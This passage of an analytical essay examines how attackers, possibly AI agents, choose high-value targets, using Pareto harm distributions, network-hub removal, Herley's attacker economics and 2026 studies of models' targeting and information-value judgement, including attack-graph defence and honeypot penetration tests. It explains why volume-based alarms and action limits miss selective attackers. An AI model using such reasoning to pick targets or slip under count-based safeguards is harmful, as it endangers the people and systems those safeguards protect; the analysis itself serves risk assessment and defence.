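| 2 | 45% | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 34% | 5% | 1% |
| All items equal | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |

The row for α = 1.16 is the familiar 80–20 rule.

Suppose the archive holds 300,000 records and the harm a false entry could do follows a Pareto distribution with shape parameter α. On an average day, the alarm lets a little under 300 extra edits pass, about 0.1% of the records. An intruder who could rank the records perfectly could do 39% of the possible harm in one night if α is 1.16, but only 3% if α is 2. Random edits would do about 0.1% in either case.

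At α = 2, a few hundred edits can't do most of the damage, but each well-chosen edit still does about 32 times as much harm as a random one, which would justify a lot of research. Ranking targets can therefore be worth an attacker's effort even when α is much too large for a handful of actions to be catastrophic.

These figures could be inaccurate for two reasons. When α is close to 1, a few enormous items make up most of the total, so any particular archive might differ widely from the formula. The total harm also may not equal the sum of the individual harms. For example, the hundredth forged land title might do less damage than the first, because by then the courts would have stopped trusting the register.

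### Networks and their hubs

Importance can also come from how items are connected. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two kinds of computer-generated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one kind, nearly all the nodes had about the same number of links. In the other, called scale-free, most nodes had only a few links and a small number of hubs had a great many. The researchers removed nodes either at random or from the most connected down, and measured the average length of the shortest path between two remaining nodes.

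Removing the best-connected 5% of nodes doubled the scale-free network's path length, while removing 5% at random left it unchanged. In the even network, random and targeted removal had nearly the same effect because there were no hubs to target.

A rule in *Network Robustness Revisited* (Gross and Barth, 2022) helps to explain this. It uses the average number of other links at a node reached by following a random link. If that average is above 1, a large, randomly wired network has one main piece that contains a sizeable share of its nodes. In a small invented network, ten hubs have 99 links each and 990 other nodes have one link each. Half of all link ends are at hubs, which have 98 other links each, and half are at nodes with no other links, so the average is 49. Removing ten nodes at random lowers it to about 48.5, while removing the ten hubs lowers it to zero and leaves only pairs and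 single nodes.

The simulated networks were much less fragile than the invented one. In a network of 10,000 nodes, losing 5% means losing 500, which any count of losses would show. The scale-free network broke into fragments only after losing about 18% of its nodes, best connected first, compared with 28% for the even network. The scale-free network's links followed a distribution equivalent to α = 2, so its ten best-connected nodes held only about 3% of all link ends. Albert and colleagues showed that the choice of targets matters a great deal in uneven networks, but they did not show that hitting a handful of well-chosen targets is always enough to break one up.

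Gross and Barth write that the robustness of scale-free networks is famous, but its caveats are known mainly to experts. Their rule assumes random wiring, and it is easy to design networks that break it. A network can average 100 further links and have no main piece, or average 0.01 and still have one. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review by Albert and Barabási, covers only the pattern of links, though it acknowledges that robustness almost always has a dynamic side. When a node fails, its traffic may shift to its neighbours and overload them, or somebody may repair it within the hour. The number of links a node has is therefore only a rough guide to how much harm its loss would cause.

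### What it costs an attacker to choose

Close to two billion people used the internet, and many neglected basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm each year. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2010) tried to explain this by looking at attackers' costs. A scalable attack, such as spam, costs almost the same however many people it reaches. Once the equipment is in place, sending ten million phishing emails costs negligibly more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's report on Herley's talk, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. A targeted attack takes work on each person, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much.

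An attacker's income is the number of people attacked, times the share who succumb, times the average amount taken from each victim. One documented campaign sent 350 million spam emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign cost as much as it earned, the same budget would fund 386 targeted attacks that each took an hour of minimum-wage work. The targeted attacker would therefore reach about 900,000 times fewer people. In an experiment that Herley cites, personalised phishing emails fooled 72% of recipients and generic ones 16%, a factor of 4.5. Even with that higher success rate, the targeted attacker would have to take about 200,000 times as much from the average victim to match the spammer's income.

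Targeting helps an attacker only when a few people are worth far more than the rest and the attacker can tell who they are. If everyone is worth the same, or if the attacker can't tell who is worth more, they can do no better than pick at random, and spam does that with less effort.

Herley adds that where value is concentrated, hardly anyone is worth more than average, so targeted attackers ignore nearly everybody. As an example, Herley says that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. That figure is hard to believe, because a Pareto distribution with 2% of people above average would have an α of about 1.02, and the richest 0.1% would own more than 80% of all wealth. But the argument still holds with a less extreme figure. At α = 1.16, about 10% of people are above average, and a targeted attacker would still ignore the other 90%.

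Even a visibly rich target may not fall for the attack. Herley took up this problem in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), which treats the attacker as a kind of detector. The attacker's false positives are people who cost effort and yield nothing. Suppose a share d of the population is viable, meaning that an attack on them would pay. Each success brings a net gain G and each failure costs C. Attacking everyone is profitable only if

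d > C / (G + C)

so if one person in a hundred is viable, a success must bring 99 times what a failure costs. When it brings less, the attacker has to rank people by how promising they look and stop partway down the list. The most profitable place to stop is where a person with that score is (1 − d)/d × C/G times as common among viable targets as among the rest. The rarer the viable targets, the earlier the attacker should stop.

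In one of Herley's examples, the attacker can tell a random viable target from a random non-viable one 90% of the time, and gains nine times as much from a success as he loses from a failure. If 10% of people are viable targets, an attacker following the most profitable plan attacks about 82% of those viable targets. If 1% are viable, he attacks only 34% of them. A tenfold drop in viable targets therefore cuts the number of successes 24-fold. This is Axelsson's base-rate problem, but here it protects the potential victims.

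When viable targets are rare, finding them takes an accuracy that few methods in any field reach. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley considers an attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts when one person in 10,000 is viable. That attacker must find signs that are 500 times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. A positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, even though medical researchers have had decades of work and millions of examples to learn from. An attacker also needs examples but can get them only by finding victims, which Herley calls a Catch-22.

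Absurd emails about stolen Nigerian millions help scammers avoid spending time on people who won't fall for the fraud. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence that the scammer has to handle by hand. Most people who would eventually see through the fraud see through it at once and never reply. A more believable story would attract more victims, but also many more doubters who would waste the scammer's time.

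Attackers also need money to keep going until they succeed. If a success brings 1,000 times what a failure costs, the most profitable plan may succeed only about once in 1,000 attempts. An attacker who follows it has a 37% chance of finding no victim in the first 1,000. At $20 an attempt, the attacker would then have lost $20,000 and be unable to tell whether the plan was bad or they were only unlucky. Herley expects attackers with limited budgets to stick to safer prospects and leave most viable targets alone.

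These models describe attackers who want money, and getting it is much of the difficulty. A criminal who steals a bank password but can't make an irreversible transfer has failed, and counts the victim as a false positive. A saboteur doesn't have this problem, and neither would an AI agent pursuing some goal other than money. The archive's forger doesn't have to deceive anyone, because an intruder who can edit records can edit any land title. Viable targets are more common for these attackers than in Herley's examples, and choosing is easier.

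### Two opposed predictions about AI

AI could make it easier to act on each target and to find out which targets matter. These two changes have opposite effects on whether choosing targets is worthwhile. To see this in the pump example, suppose the waterworks can now replace as many pumps as it likes, at a cost of r each. If r is below 25, an engineer who knows nothing should replace all four, for a gain of 100 − 4r. An engineer who knows which pump is faulty replaces one and gains 100 − r. Perfect information is now worth 3r, and the test that narrows four pumps to two is worth 2r.

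At r = 20 the test is worth 40, so the engineer should buy it at a price of 10. At r = 1 it is worth only 2, so the engineer should skip it and replace everything, unless the price of the test also falls, from 10 to 1. Similarly, if the resources needed to act fall faster than those needed for research, attackers have less reason to choose targets, and AI should bring more bulk harm. If the resources needed for research fall faster, choosing becomes both more accurate and more worthwhile, and AI should bring more selective harm.

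Herley's 2012 formulas give rough estimates of this. In this example, a population of 200 million includes 2,000 viable targets, and the attacker ranks a viable target above a non-viable one 90% of the time. A successful attack gains 100 times as much as a failed one loses. The table shows rounded results for the most profitable plan and the number of victims if a count-based safeguard stops the attacker after 1,000 attempts.

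| Change | Attempts | Victims | Attempts per victim | Victims with a limit of 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 4 | 65 | 4 |
| A failed attempt costs a hundredth as much | 3 million | 720 | 4,100 | 9 |
| Ranking accuracy rises from 90% to 99% | 19,000 | 650 | 29 | 240 |
| Both | 1.9 million | 1,700 | 1,200 | 240 |

Without a limit on the attacker's actions, cheaper attempts and better ranking produce about the same number of victims. The limit removes almost all the gain from cheaper attempts, cutting the number of victims from 720 to nine, but an attacker with better ranking still finds more than a third as many victims as before. The model treats all victims as equally valuable, so it probably understates the value of good ranking when a few victims hold most of the value. It also assumes that the limit covers everything the attacker does, whereas most real limits apply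 to each account separately.

Limiting the number of actions can also make information more valuable. If the waterworks may replace only one pump, perfect information is worth 75 again, however cheap pumps become. Likewise, a count-based safeguard that works well against bulk harm gives anyone operating within it more reason to learn about the targets, so defenders who use such limits should expect the remaining attackers to be more selective.

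For a single target with several layers of defence, more layers can make up for cheaper attempts. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers AI attackers that try something different every time, so that one failure does not mean they will all fail. If an attempt gets past each of n layers with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts gets past them all is

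1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

While any one attempt is unlikely to get through every layer, each extra layer multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by 1/p, where p is the chance that the layer fails. If each layer fails 10% of the time, three more layers offset a thousandfold increase in attempts. If each fails 43% of the time, it takes eight or nine. Lohn concludes that relatively small improvements in defence can make up for exponential growth in the number of attempts.

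That is reassuring about low-effort attacks, but by the same formula, studying a target can greatly improve an attacker's chances. Suppose an attacker studies a target with ten layers and finds weak points that raise the chance of getting past each layer from 43% to 60%. This helps as much as making 28 times as many attempts. The calculation also holds only if the layers fail independently, which they don't if one administrator's password opens several of them.

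Both changes in the table increase the total number of attacks, so that total can't show which prediction is right. The number of attempts per victim would be much more informative. If cheaper effort is the stronger force, attempts per victim should rise and the average loss per victim should fall. Attackers should start giving people of modest means the personal attention that used to be too expensive. On Herley's 2010 figures for one spam campaign, personalising an email was profitable only if it added less than about $0.00002 to the cost. A model that did it for a hundredth of a cent would have been five times too expensive. Scam emails should also become more believable, because scammers whose software answers the replies have less need to deter sceptical recipients.

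If easier research on targets has a stronger effect than easier attacks, attempts per victim should fall and losses per victim should rise. Intruders should spend more time reading and less time changing things, and a growing share of serious incidents should involve no unusual volume of activity. Where value is spread evenly or nobody can see it, none of this should happen, and only easier attacks would make a difference.

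Attempts per victim are hard to measure because failed attempts often leave no record. Alarms that respond to volume also detect bulk attacks more easily than selective ones, so reports of real misuse underrepresent selective attacks. A lack of reported selective attacks is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. If reports of them clearly rose despite this bias, that would strongly suggest that research on targets had become easier or better.

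## Experiments on whether models know what information is worth

An engineer who understands the four pumps will pay 10 for a test worth 25, but not 30. The archive's intruder faces a similar decision before forging anything, which is whether another hour with the catalogue would improve the choice of record enough to justify the time. In 2026, several research groups gave AI models decisions like the engineer's and scored what they did. The tasks, all harmless, were guessing cities, planning laboratory work, looking things up and shopping.

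### Asking

In the game Guess My City, one player thinks of a city and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) used the world's 40 most populous cities and scored each question by how far it shortened the list. A question that cuts the list from N cities to M gains log₂ N − log₂ M bits, so halving the list gains one bit. Getting from 40 cities to one takes 5.32 bits, so a player who always halved the list would need five or six questions.

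A separate model answered the questions and crossed out the cities each answer excluded. In one version of the game, the player saw the remaining cities before every question. In the other, it saw only the conversation and had to work out which cities remained. Each model played 120 games of each version, with up to 30 questions per game.

| Model | List visible: games won | List visible: questions per game | List hidden: games won | List hidden: questions per game |
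|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, with written reasoning | 100% | 7.1 | 93% | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, without | 100% | 8.0 | 10% | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, with written reasoning | 100% | 8.9 | 94% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, without | 77% | 16.0 | 8% | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without | 100% | 9.3 | 81% | 18.7 |

With the list in view, the best model came close to perfect halving. Hiding the list hurt every model, and it nearly disabled the Qwen models that answered without writing out their reasoning first. Llama-3.1-8B still won 81% of its games without any written reasoning, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. (The two Qwen3-30B rows also compare separately trained releases, not one model with a switch.)

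The information score adds less than it seems to, because a won game always gains 5.32 bits in total, so the gain per question is roughly inversely proportional to the number of questions. The score is more useful for lost games. With the list hidden and no written reasoning, Qwen3-8B gained 4.95 of the 5.32 bits on average but won only 8% of the time. It had usually excluded nearly every wrong city but kept asking questions without naming the right one.

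Bits also measure the amount of information, not its worth. In the game, every city matters equally and every question counts the same. Learning a pump's serial number could supply many bits without helping anyone.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from Cambridge and MIT that also accounts for the stakes and the burden of interrupting the user. Before each question to a user, the model does something like the calculation for the pumps. It first estimates how likely each possible answer to the whole problem is. For each question it might ask, it then predicts the replies and estimates the odds again after each one. The method uses these estimates to calculate each question's net gain, subtracting a penalty for the interruption. The model asks the question with the largest gain, or acts if no gain is positive.

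One task mixed two guessing games. Naming the right animal earned 1 point, and diagnosing the right disease earned 10. A question that raises the chance of being right by two percentage points is therefore worth 0.02 points in the animal game and 0.2 in the medical one. If each question deducts 0.05 points, the model should ask such a question in the medical game but not in the animal game. Other tasks involved choosing a flight for a user and shopping from a vague request. The experiments tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

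When the models were told only to ask when necessary, they did better than when they followed a rigid rule, but their results were inconsistent and worse than those of more structured methods. Adding the calculation worked much better. By the researchers' count, it matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though they had tuned the rivals separately for each task and cost. These are Gemini's scores on the mixed guessing game.

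| Cost of a question | With the added calculation | Best tuned rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

In the last row, the best alternative is a model that never asks questions. With accurate estimates, the calculation should do at least as well on average, so Gemini probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, and diseases carried ten times the reward.

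The models also had less to do than a person in the same position, because the researchers supplied the list of possible questions. The models chose questions from the list and decided when to stop, but did not have to come up with any themselves.

### Designing

Suppose a neural network has improved after engineers changed six of its components, and nobody knows which change was responsible. An experimenter can switch components off and see whether the improvement disappears, repeating each run to average out chance. Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Informative Actions*, gave models 30 invented problems of this kind. A design consists of the components to switch off and a number of repeats from 2 to 12, which makes 693 possible designs. Each has a cost:

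cost = 1 + 0.6 × (components switched off) + 0.35 × (repeats)

The models saw this formula and a budget of 4, 6 or 8. The information in a design is the expected fall in uncertainty about which component was responsible. The score is then

(information ÷ cost of the chosen design) / (information ÷ cost of the best affordable design)

and a design that exceeds the budget scores zero. In one problem with a budget of 8, a DeepSeek model proposed switching off two components with eight repeats. That costs 5.00 and scored 56%. Asked again in a slightly different format, it proposed switching off all six with nine repeats, which costs 7.75 and scored 94%.

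When the models had to specify a whole design, DeepSeek scored 74% to 77% on average and Qwen3.8-27B scored 53% to 61%, depending on the reasoning setting. When they only had to name an action and give a reason, both scored 13.4% in every setting.

The 13.4% score is almost no evidence about the models, because an engineer with perfect judgement would have scored the same in that condition. The scoring software kept the action's name, discarded the reason, and substituted the same four generic designs each time. The score is the average for those four designs, with zero for any that exceed the budget. When the researchers asked DeepSeek for longer reasons that discussed components and repeats, the score hardly changed, because the software discarded those too.

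A fairer comparison is a random design within the budget, which scores 44%. On a scale where random choice is 0 and the best choice is 1, DeepSeek reached about 0.54 to 0.59 and Qwen3.8-27B about 0.16 to 0.30. Both models therefore had some judgement about experiments, though Qwen3.8-27B had rather little. Its raw score rose from 61% to 70% without further training when the researchers had it criticise and revise its own draft. DeepSeek did not improve with revision or with a setting that allowed more reasoning.

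It is less clear whether the formula measures what a scientist would call a good experiment, because nobody ran any of the experiments. As a partial check, 18 people who reported graduate research experience compared proposals based on published papers, and their rankings agreed fairly well with a similar measure of information per cost (an average correlation of 0.73). However, each participant made 60 choices, including attention checks, and 12 of the 18 finished in under ten minutes, averaging less than ten seconds a choice.

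### Stopping

Knowing when to stop looking is the part of this problem most like the intruder's hour with the catalogue. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) turned mathematical problems with known solutions into 3,300 interactive tasks and trained the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 2,200 of them. In one example, the model could inspect up to 14 options, each for a fee, before claiming one. Before this training, it found the best option, worth 93.29, early on, but then inspected all the others "to ensure I'm not missing a better option". The fees came to 134, leaving a net score of −40.71. After training, it stopped at eight inspections, which cost 27, and claimed the same option for a net score of 66.29.

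Shen and colleagues present this as an illustration, and the averages are less dramatic. The example appears to come from a family of search tasks in which the average score rose only from 0.310 to 0.376, the smallest gain among the study's eleven families. Inspecting everything scores 0 on that family's scale, so the untrained model can't have made this mistake every time. A score of 1 requires going straight to the option that turns out best, which is possible only by luck. The average rose from 0.350 to 0.767 in a related family, where options appear one at a time and the model can't go back to one it has passed.

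Across five families of planning problem, such as stocking a shop or routing a van, training raised the average score from 0.204 to 0.815. Missing information explained little of the untrained model's failure. It scored 0.962 when the researchers wrote the same problems out in full and asked for an answer, but only 0.231 when they told it all the hidden figures and still made it act step by step. In one seven-period task, it had already uncovered every figure it needed but still spent 27 of its 29 units of budget in the first three periods. In another, it committed itself after checking four of eight items, so it could check too little as well as too much. These results come from a single training run.

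In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) isolated the decision of when to stop gathering information, using a game with three boxes, one of which holds a prize worth 1. The player may check boxes before guessing, but each check multiplies the prize by a factor below 1. If the boxes have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of holding the prize and the factor is 0.9, checking first is worth 0.86 on average, while guessing at once is worth 0.60. If the factor is 0.5, checking first is worth only 0.45, so the player should guess at once.

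Unaided, the small model Qwen3-8B followed the study's optimal strategy in 23% of games. When the researchers told it the chances, it did so in 94%. But the unaided model had not known the chances, and no player can reliably find the best move without them, so much of the difference comes from missing facts and not from missing judgement. The 94% is the more informative figure, because it shows that a small model can weigh a cost against an uncertain benefit when it has the numbers. It also needs room to reason: with the chances but without written reasoning, the figure was 20%. (The strategy itself, as the study states it, is slightly off. It tells the player to check whenever no box's chance exceeds the factor. With three equally likely boxes and a factor of 0.4, that is worth 0.27, and guessing at once is worth 0.33.)

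The benefit was smaller in more realistic tasks, where the chances had to be estimated. On trivia questions where the model could look up the answer for a penalty, using estimated chances raised the average reward from 0.283 to 0.293. On a task of reading data files in unknown formats, it raised the average from 0.229 to 0.240. Before the researchers corrected it statistically, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on the trivia questions differed from its accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. Ordinary training on rewards raised the file-reading score to 0.259, but the model learned to always test the format first, whatever the penalty. Training with the estimated chances raised the score to 0.268, and the model's behaviour still varied with the penalty.

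A model that searches the web needs to estimate how much another search would help. Ning, Li and Kong (2026) measured this in *SearchHorizonBench* by saving a model's work on a question and continuing from that point several times, with search allowed in some runs and not in others. On 1,632 questions, searching raised the success rate by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The benefit varied greatly between questions, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points, so a system that could predict it would avoid many pointless searches.

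Even the best of the tested predictors explained less than 2% of the variation in benefit, and training on 1,100 questions did not help much. A DeepSeek model's forecasts of the benefit had a mean squared error of 0.077, against 0.046 for giving every question the same historical average, though the model made them with reasoning switched off, which may have made them less accurate. Correcting the forecasts with past results made them much better at predicting success, but almost entirely by identifying the hard questions, and a hard question may be one that no search will answer. Ning and colleagues did not test human forecasters, so some of the variation in benefit may be unpredictable for anyone.

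Estimating what a search is worth also uses tokens (the word fragments that models process). One rule had the model answer each question twice and search only when the two answers disagreed. Searching less often saved 3,451 tokens per question compared with always searching, but the two trial answers used 2,210 of those. Accuracy also fell by 1.9 points. At the study's main token price, the rule did worse than treating every question the same way.

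### Acting

In all of these tests, researchers infer a model's judgement from its choices. Two studies from late 2026 also used probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a model's internal activity to see whether some fact can be read from it.

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three models navigate a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles and shop on a simulated website. On the grid, a move was better if it left a shorter path to the goal, given the obstacles found so far. In the shop, the researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by having the model continue from that click 40 times. They fitted probes to predict which action was better and compared the probes' predictions with the models' actions.

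On the grid, the probe picked the right move and the model the wrong one in 34% to 58% of the positions tested. The opposite happened in less than 2%. In the shop, the probe alone was right in 40% to 44% of cases and the model alone in 8% to 13%. Many of the models' bad moves took them back and forth between the same squares, although their observations had already shown that the way was blocked.

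A probe's success is limited evidence that the model knows the best move. Luo and colleagues trained the probes on correct answers, so a probe might work out the best move from the map in the model's internal activity even if the model never did. They therefore also altered the activity. Pushing it in the direction the probe had found had little effect. A direction learned from how the activity changes when one action becomes better than another worked more consistently, raising the success rate on the grid from 14% to 30% for the weakest model and from 59% to 68% for the strongest. Some of this gain may come from the controller, which also replaced moves into known obstacles with legal ones.

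Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, put a number on the mismatch. They had the model gpt-oss-20b fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on one nine-by-nine grid, over 3,194 decisions. In the notation used for the pumps, their belief–action gap is

maxₐ E[u(a, θ)] − E[u(chosen action, θ)]

where θ is the model's true position and the average runs over the positions that a probe considers possible. It is the value lost by not taking the best action on the information available. Adding the value of perfect information about the position gives the total expected loss.

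The gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314, because the model's position was harder to read with the probes after reasoning. Reasoning seems to have made the model's choices fit its information better without making the information more precise. The figure before reasoning is less reliable, though. The researchers inferred the payoffs u from the model's own moves, and before reasoning these payoffs predicted only 29% of new moves, when guessing among four directions would get 25%. After reasoning, they predicted 45%.

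Other findings in the study do not depend on inferred payoffs. In three cases the model correctly reported a wall in the direction it had chosen and walked into it anyway. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice, even late in its reasoning, usually changed its move. Editing its internal activity towards a particular move worked in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random edit. Okcu and colleagues therefore warn that information a probe can read does not necessarily control what the model does.

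In a purely behavioural test, a good choice is evidence that a model has targeting judgement, but a bad choice is only weak evidence that it lacks it. If an evaluator asks one of these models for the archive's four most damaging records and gets a poor answer, that result applies to the model as it was run, with that prompt. This is the right measurement if nobody can change the model, but the same model may do much better if a user can retrain it, let it reason for longer or supply a few probabilities. Shen and colleagues' training quadrupled the average score on the five planning families while changing the model's word-by-word output only modestly, which they take as consistent with drawing out an ability that was already there.

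### Stakes supplied by the researchers

No model in these studies had to discover what was at stake. The researchers told it that a diagnosis was worth ten animals, charged a stated fee for each inspection, or marked the goal on a map. In most of the tasks they also drew up the options, the step that Raiffa and Schlaifer called purely intuitive. The models did compose their own questions in Guess My City, but every city counts the same in that game. The archive has no list of what its information is worth, and these experiments did not test whether a model could draw one up.

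The models also had no reason to refuse the tasks or hide their skill, so the scores are evidence of capability, not willingness.

None of the eight studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Two of the models they did test, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025, and many of the others are small enough for researchers to run on their own machines. Shen and colleagues came closest to testing a stronger model. Without the special training, the larger Qwen3.7-Max averaged 0.429 on the five planning families, compared with 0.204 for the smaller model, but it did no better on routing. In the simulated shop of Luo and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model earned a reward of 0.293, compared with 0.509 for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model often kept browsing until its time ran out, without buying anything.

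## Experiments on whether models find the few points that matter

Finding the few critical points of a computer network requires studying what an intruder could reach from each machine. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) tested whether models can do this from the defender's side. They gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok a map of possible attacks, a list of defences and a budget, then compared the defences each model chose with the computed best choice.

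### Choosing defences on an attack graph

An attack graph shows the ways to reach a target. Its nodes are positions an attacker might hold, such as control of a workstation, and its edges are the steps from one position to the next. In this study, an attacker always gets through an undefended step. A defence multiplies the chance of success at each step it covers by a factor below 1, so a defence with a factor of 0.1 is stronger than one with 0.4. The risk that remains with a set of defences s is

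R(s) = max_π ∏ₑ pₑ(s)

where π is a path from the attacker's starting point to the target, e runs over the steps on that path, and pₑ(s) is the chance of getting through step e. The product is the chance of completing a whole path, and the maximum picks out the attacker's best path. R is a worst-case risk because it assumes that the attacker sees the defences and then takes the weakest path.

Suppose there are two separate paths to a target, one with a defence of factor 0.4 and the other with a defence of factor 0.1. The overall risk is 0.4. Adding another defence of factor 0.1 to the second path cuts the chance on that path to 0.01, but the overall risk stays at 0.4. Adding a weak defence of factor 0.5 to the first path instead halves the overall risk to 0.2.

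Malacaria and Zhang's example has four nodes: the outside world, a router, a workstation and a database. An attacker can reach the database directly or through the router, the workstation, or both. The budget covers two of four defences, c1 to c4, which have factors of 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. A buyer who chose the two strongest would take c3 and c4, which have the lowest factors. But the best pair is c1 and c3, presumably because c4 leaves open a path that c1 covers.

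The main test used seven graphs based on well-documented kinds of attack, with three or four budgets for each. For each defence, the models saw one rating of high, medium or low for its effectiveness and another for how certain that rating was. The researchers converted these ratings into factors from 0.1 to 0.9 to compute the optimum, but the models didn't see the factors. This could explain part of any gap between a model's result and the optimum.

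On the first four graphs, all four models chose plans close to the lowest possible risk. On the other three a clear gap remained, though Claude's plans were the closest to the optimum and Malacaria and Zhang describe them as near-optimal. Two simple rules, buying the strongest defences first and buying those that covered the most steps, gave less consistent results than the models.

Only one of the first four graphs has more than two paths, which makes the good results on them less impressive. The supply-chain graph has a single path, so a model doesn't have to find the weakest one and only needs to get the most protection from its budget.

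### Judging other plans

The same four models then rated eight anonymous plans for each graph and budget, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 6 (excellent). These were the models' own four plans, the optimal plan, two plans from the simple rules, and a deliberately poor plan that used at least 80% of the budget to little effect. The optimal plan averaged 4.82, the models' plans 4.29 to 4.63, the simple rules' plans 3.55 and 3.91, and the poor plan 1.76.

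A perfect judge would always give a higher rating to a plan with a lower risk, for a rank correlation of −1.

| Attack | Nodes | Paths | Defences on offer | Correlation of risk with rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Industrial plant, simple | 6 | 2 | 5 | −0.87 |
| 2. Ransomware | 7 | 2 | 37 | −0.58 |
| 3. Industrial plant, detailed | 15 | 12 | 16 | −0.73 |
| 4. Software supply chain | 14 | 1 | 13 | −0.56 |
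| 5. Cloud services | 15 | 6 | 11 | −0.36 |
| 6. Shop payment terminals | 20 | 12 | 13 | −0.32 |
| 7. Container platform | 30 | 44 | 17 | −0.27 |

The models' judgement was clearly worse on the largest graphs, but size can't be the whole explanation. The models did far better on graph 3 than on graph 6, which also has 12 paths, or graph 5, which also has 15 nodes. The correlations probably understate how good the models' judgement was, because Malacaria and Zhang pooled all the budgets for each graph, while the models had instructions to compare plans within one budget. A mediocre plan with a large budget can have a lower risk than the best plan with a small one and still deserve a lower rating.

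Claude's plans give separate evidence of the decline. On the first four graphs, their rank by rating nearly matched their rank by risk. On the last three, the ratings put them about two places too low out of eight. Manual inspection suggested that Claude had combined defences that looked weak individually but worked well together, and that the raters had missed this.

Labels could also change the ratings. When the researchers named the poor plan "optimal defender", its average rating rose from 1.76 to 3.44, and in 26% of cases it was rated higher than the true optimum had been without a label. With a prompt that asked for numerical scores and didn't mention reducing risk, this happened in 71% of cases. Calling the true optimum a poor strategy lowered its rating by 0.44. A model asked to rank the archive's records might likewise give too much weight to a folder called "critical", whatever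 it held.

Familiar product names mattered less. When the defences had neutral names, the ratings hardly changed as long as the graph was included. Without the graph, the rating of the strongest-first plan jumped to 5.42 and that of the optimum fell to 4.31, which is reasonable because strength was almost the only information left. Both tests covered only rating, so they don't show whether the models would have chosen equally good plans without the familiar names.

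The models could also draw rough attack graphs themselves. When they had only the names of the defences and the number of nodes and edges, their graphs averaged 6.0 out of 10 for faithfulness to the originals, compared with 7.6 when they had a full description. These scores probably overstate the models' ability, because the same four models graded the graphs and the attacks are widely documented.

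The weakness on large graphs may matter little if a model can run code and has the graph and the factors. Malacaria and Zhang asked the models to write programs for the same problem, with the factors now given as input, and ran them on 36 random graphs of 10 to 90 nodes. Every run that finished found the exact optimum. ChatGPT's program exceeded the 25-minute limit on one graph and Gemini's on seven.

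### Defence as a stand-in for attack

Choosing defences is a useful stand-in for targeting judgement because a defender has to work out which few points an attacker would need. The risk formula includes the attacker's choice of path, and the best set of defences can be computed. Models have no reason to refuse the task, because its output is a list of protections, which doesn't help anyone break in.

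But the attacker, who needs only one path, has an easier task than the defender, who has to guard them all. Once the defences are in place, standard methods can find the best path quickly, because taking logarithms turns the product of chances into a sum. Choosing the defences is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. A model that defends a large graph badly might still find the best way through it, but Malacaria and Zhang didn't test that.

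They also named the target, so the models had to find the steps that led to a database but didn't have to decide which of a company's databases would do the most harm if someone altered it. In the archive example, this is like telling the intruder to forge a land title and leaving him to work out only how to reach the register.

The computed optimum can be no better than the graph it is based on. On the payment-terminal graph, with numerical scoring, all four raters preferred a plan from Gemini that prioritized encrypting card data from the terminal to the processor. Security professionals regard this as a strong defence against card data theft, but it did not cover the paths in this graph well. The raters were wrong according to the formula, but a retailer might have agreed with them.

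### Real machines among decoys

Defenders sometimes plant decoy computers to waste an attacker's effort. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, measured how much the choice of target mattered on an isolated test network of 12 real hosts and eight decoys. An AI agent had a fixed budget for model use and scored a point for each real host it verifiably broke into.

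With a budget of $5, the agent confirmed an average of 3.66 real hosts using guided selection, 3.00 when it split the budget evenly across hosts, and 2.33 when it chose at random. It could break into at most four of the real hosts, whichever method it used. On a scale where random choice is 0 and this maximum is 1, guided selection reached about 0.8 and the even split 0.4.

There were only three runs at each budget, so these averages reflect totals of 11 hosts for guided selection, nine for the even split and seven for random choice. Much of the guided selection also depended on a scoring rule that the researchers built by hand, and the agent used o3-mini, a model from early 2025. The study shows that good selection can help an agent with a limited budget, but it provides little evidence about whether current models can select well by themselves.

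With a budget of $1, the three methods tied at 0.33 hosts because the money ran out before the choice of target could matter. Similarly, Malacaria and Zhang found that the optimum stood out most clearly from the other plans at the second of the four budgets. A test whose budget is too small or too large can therefore miss real differences in judgement.

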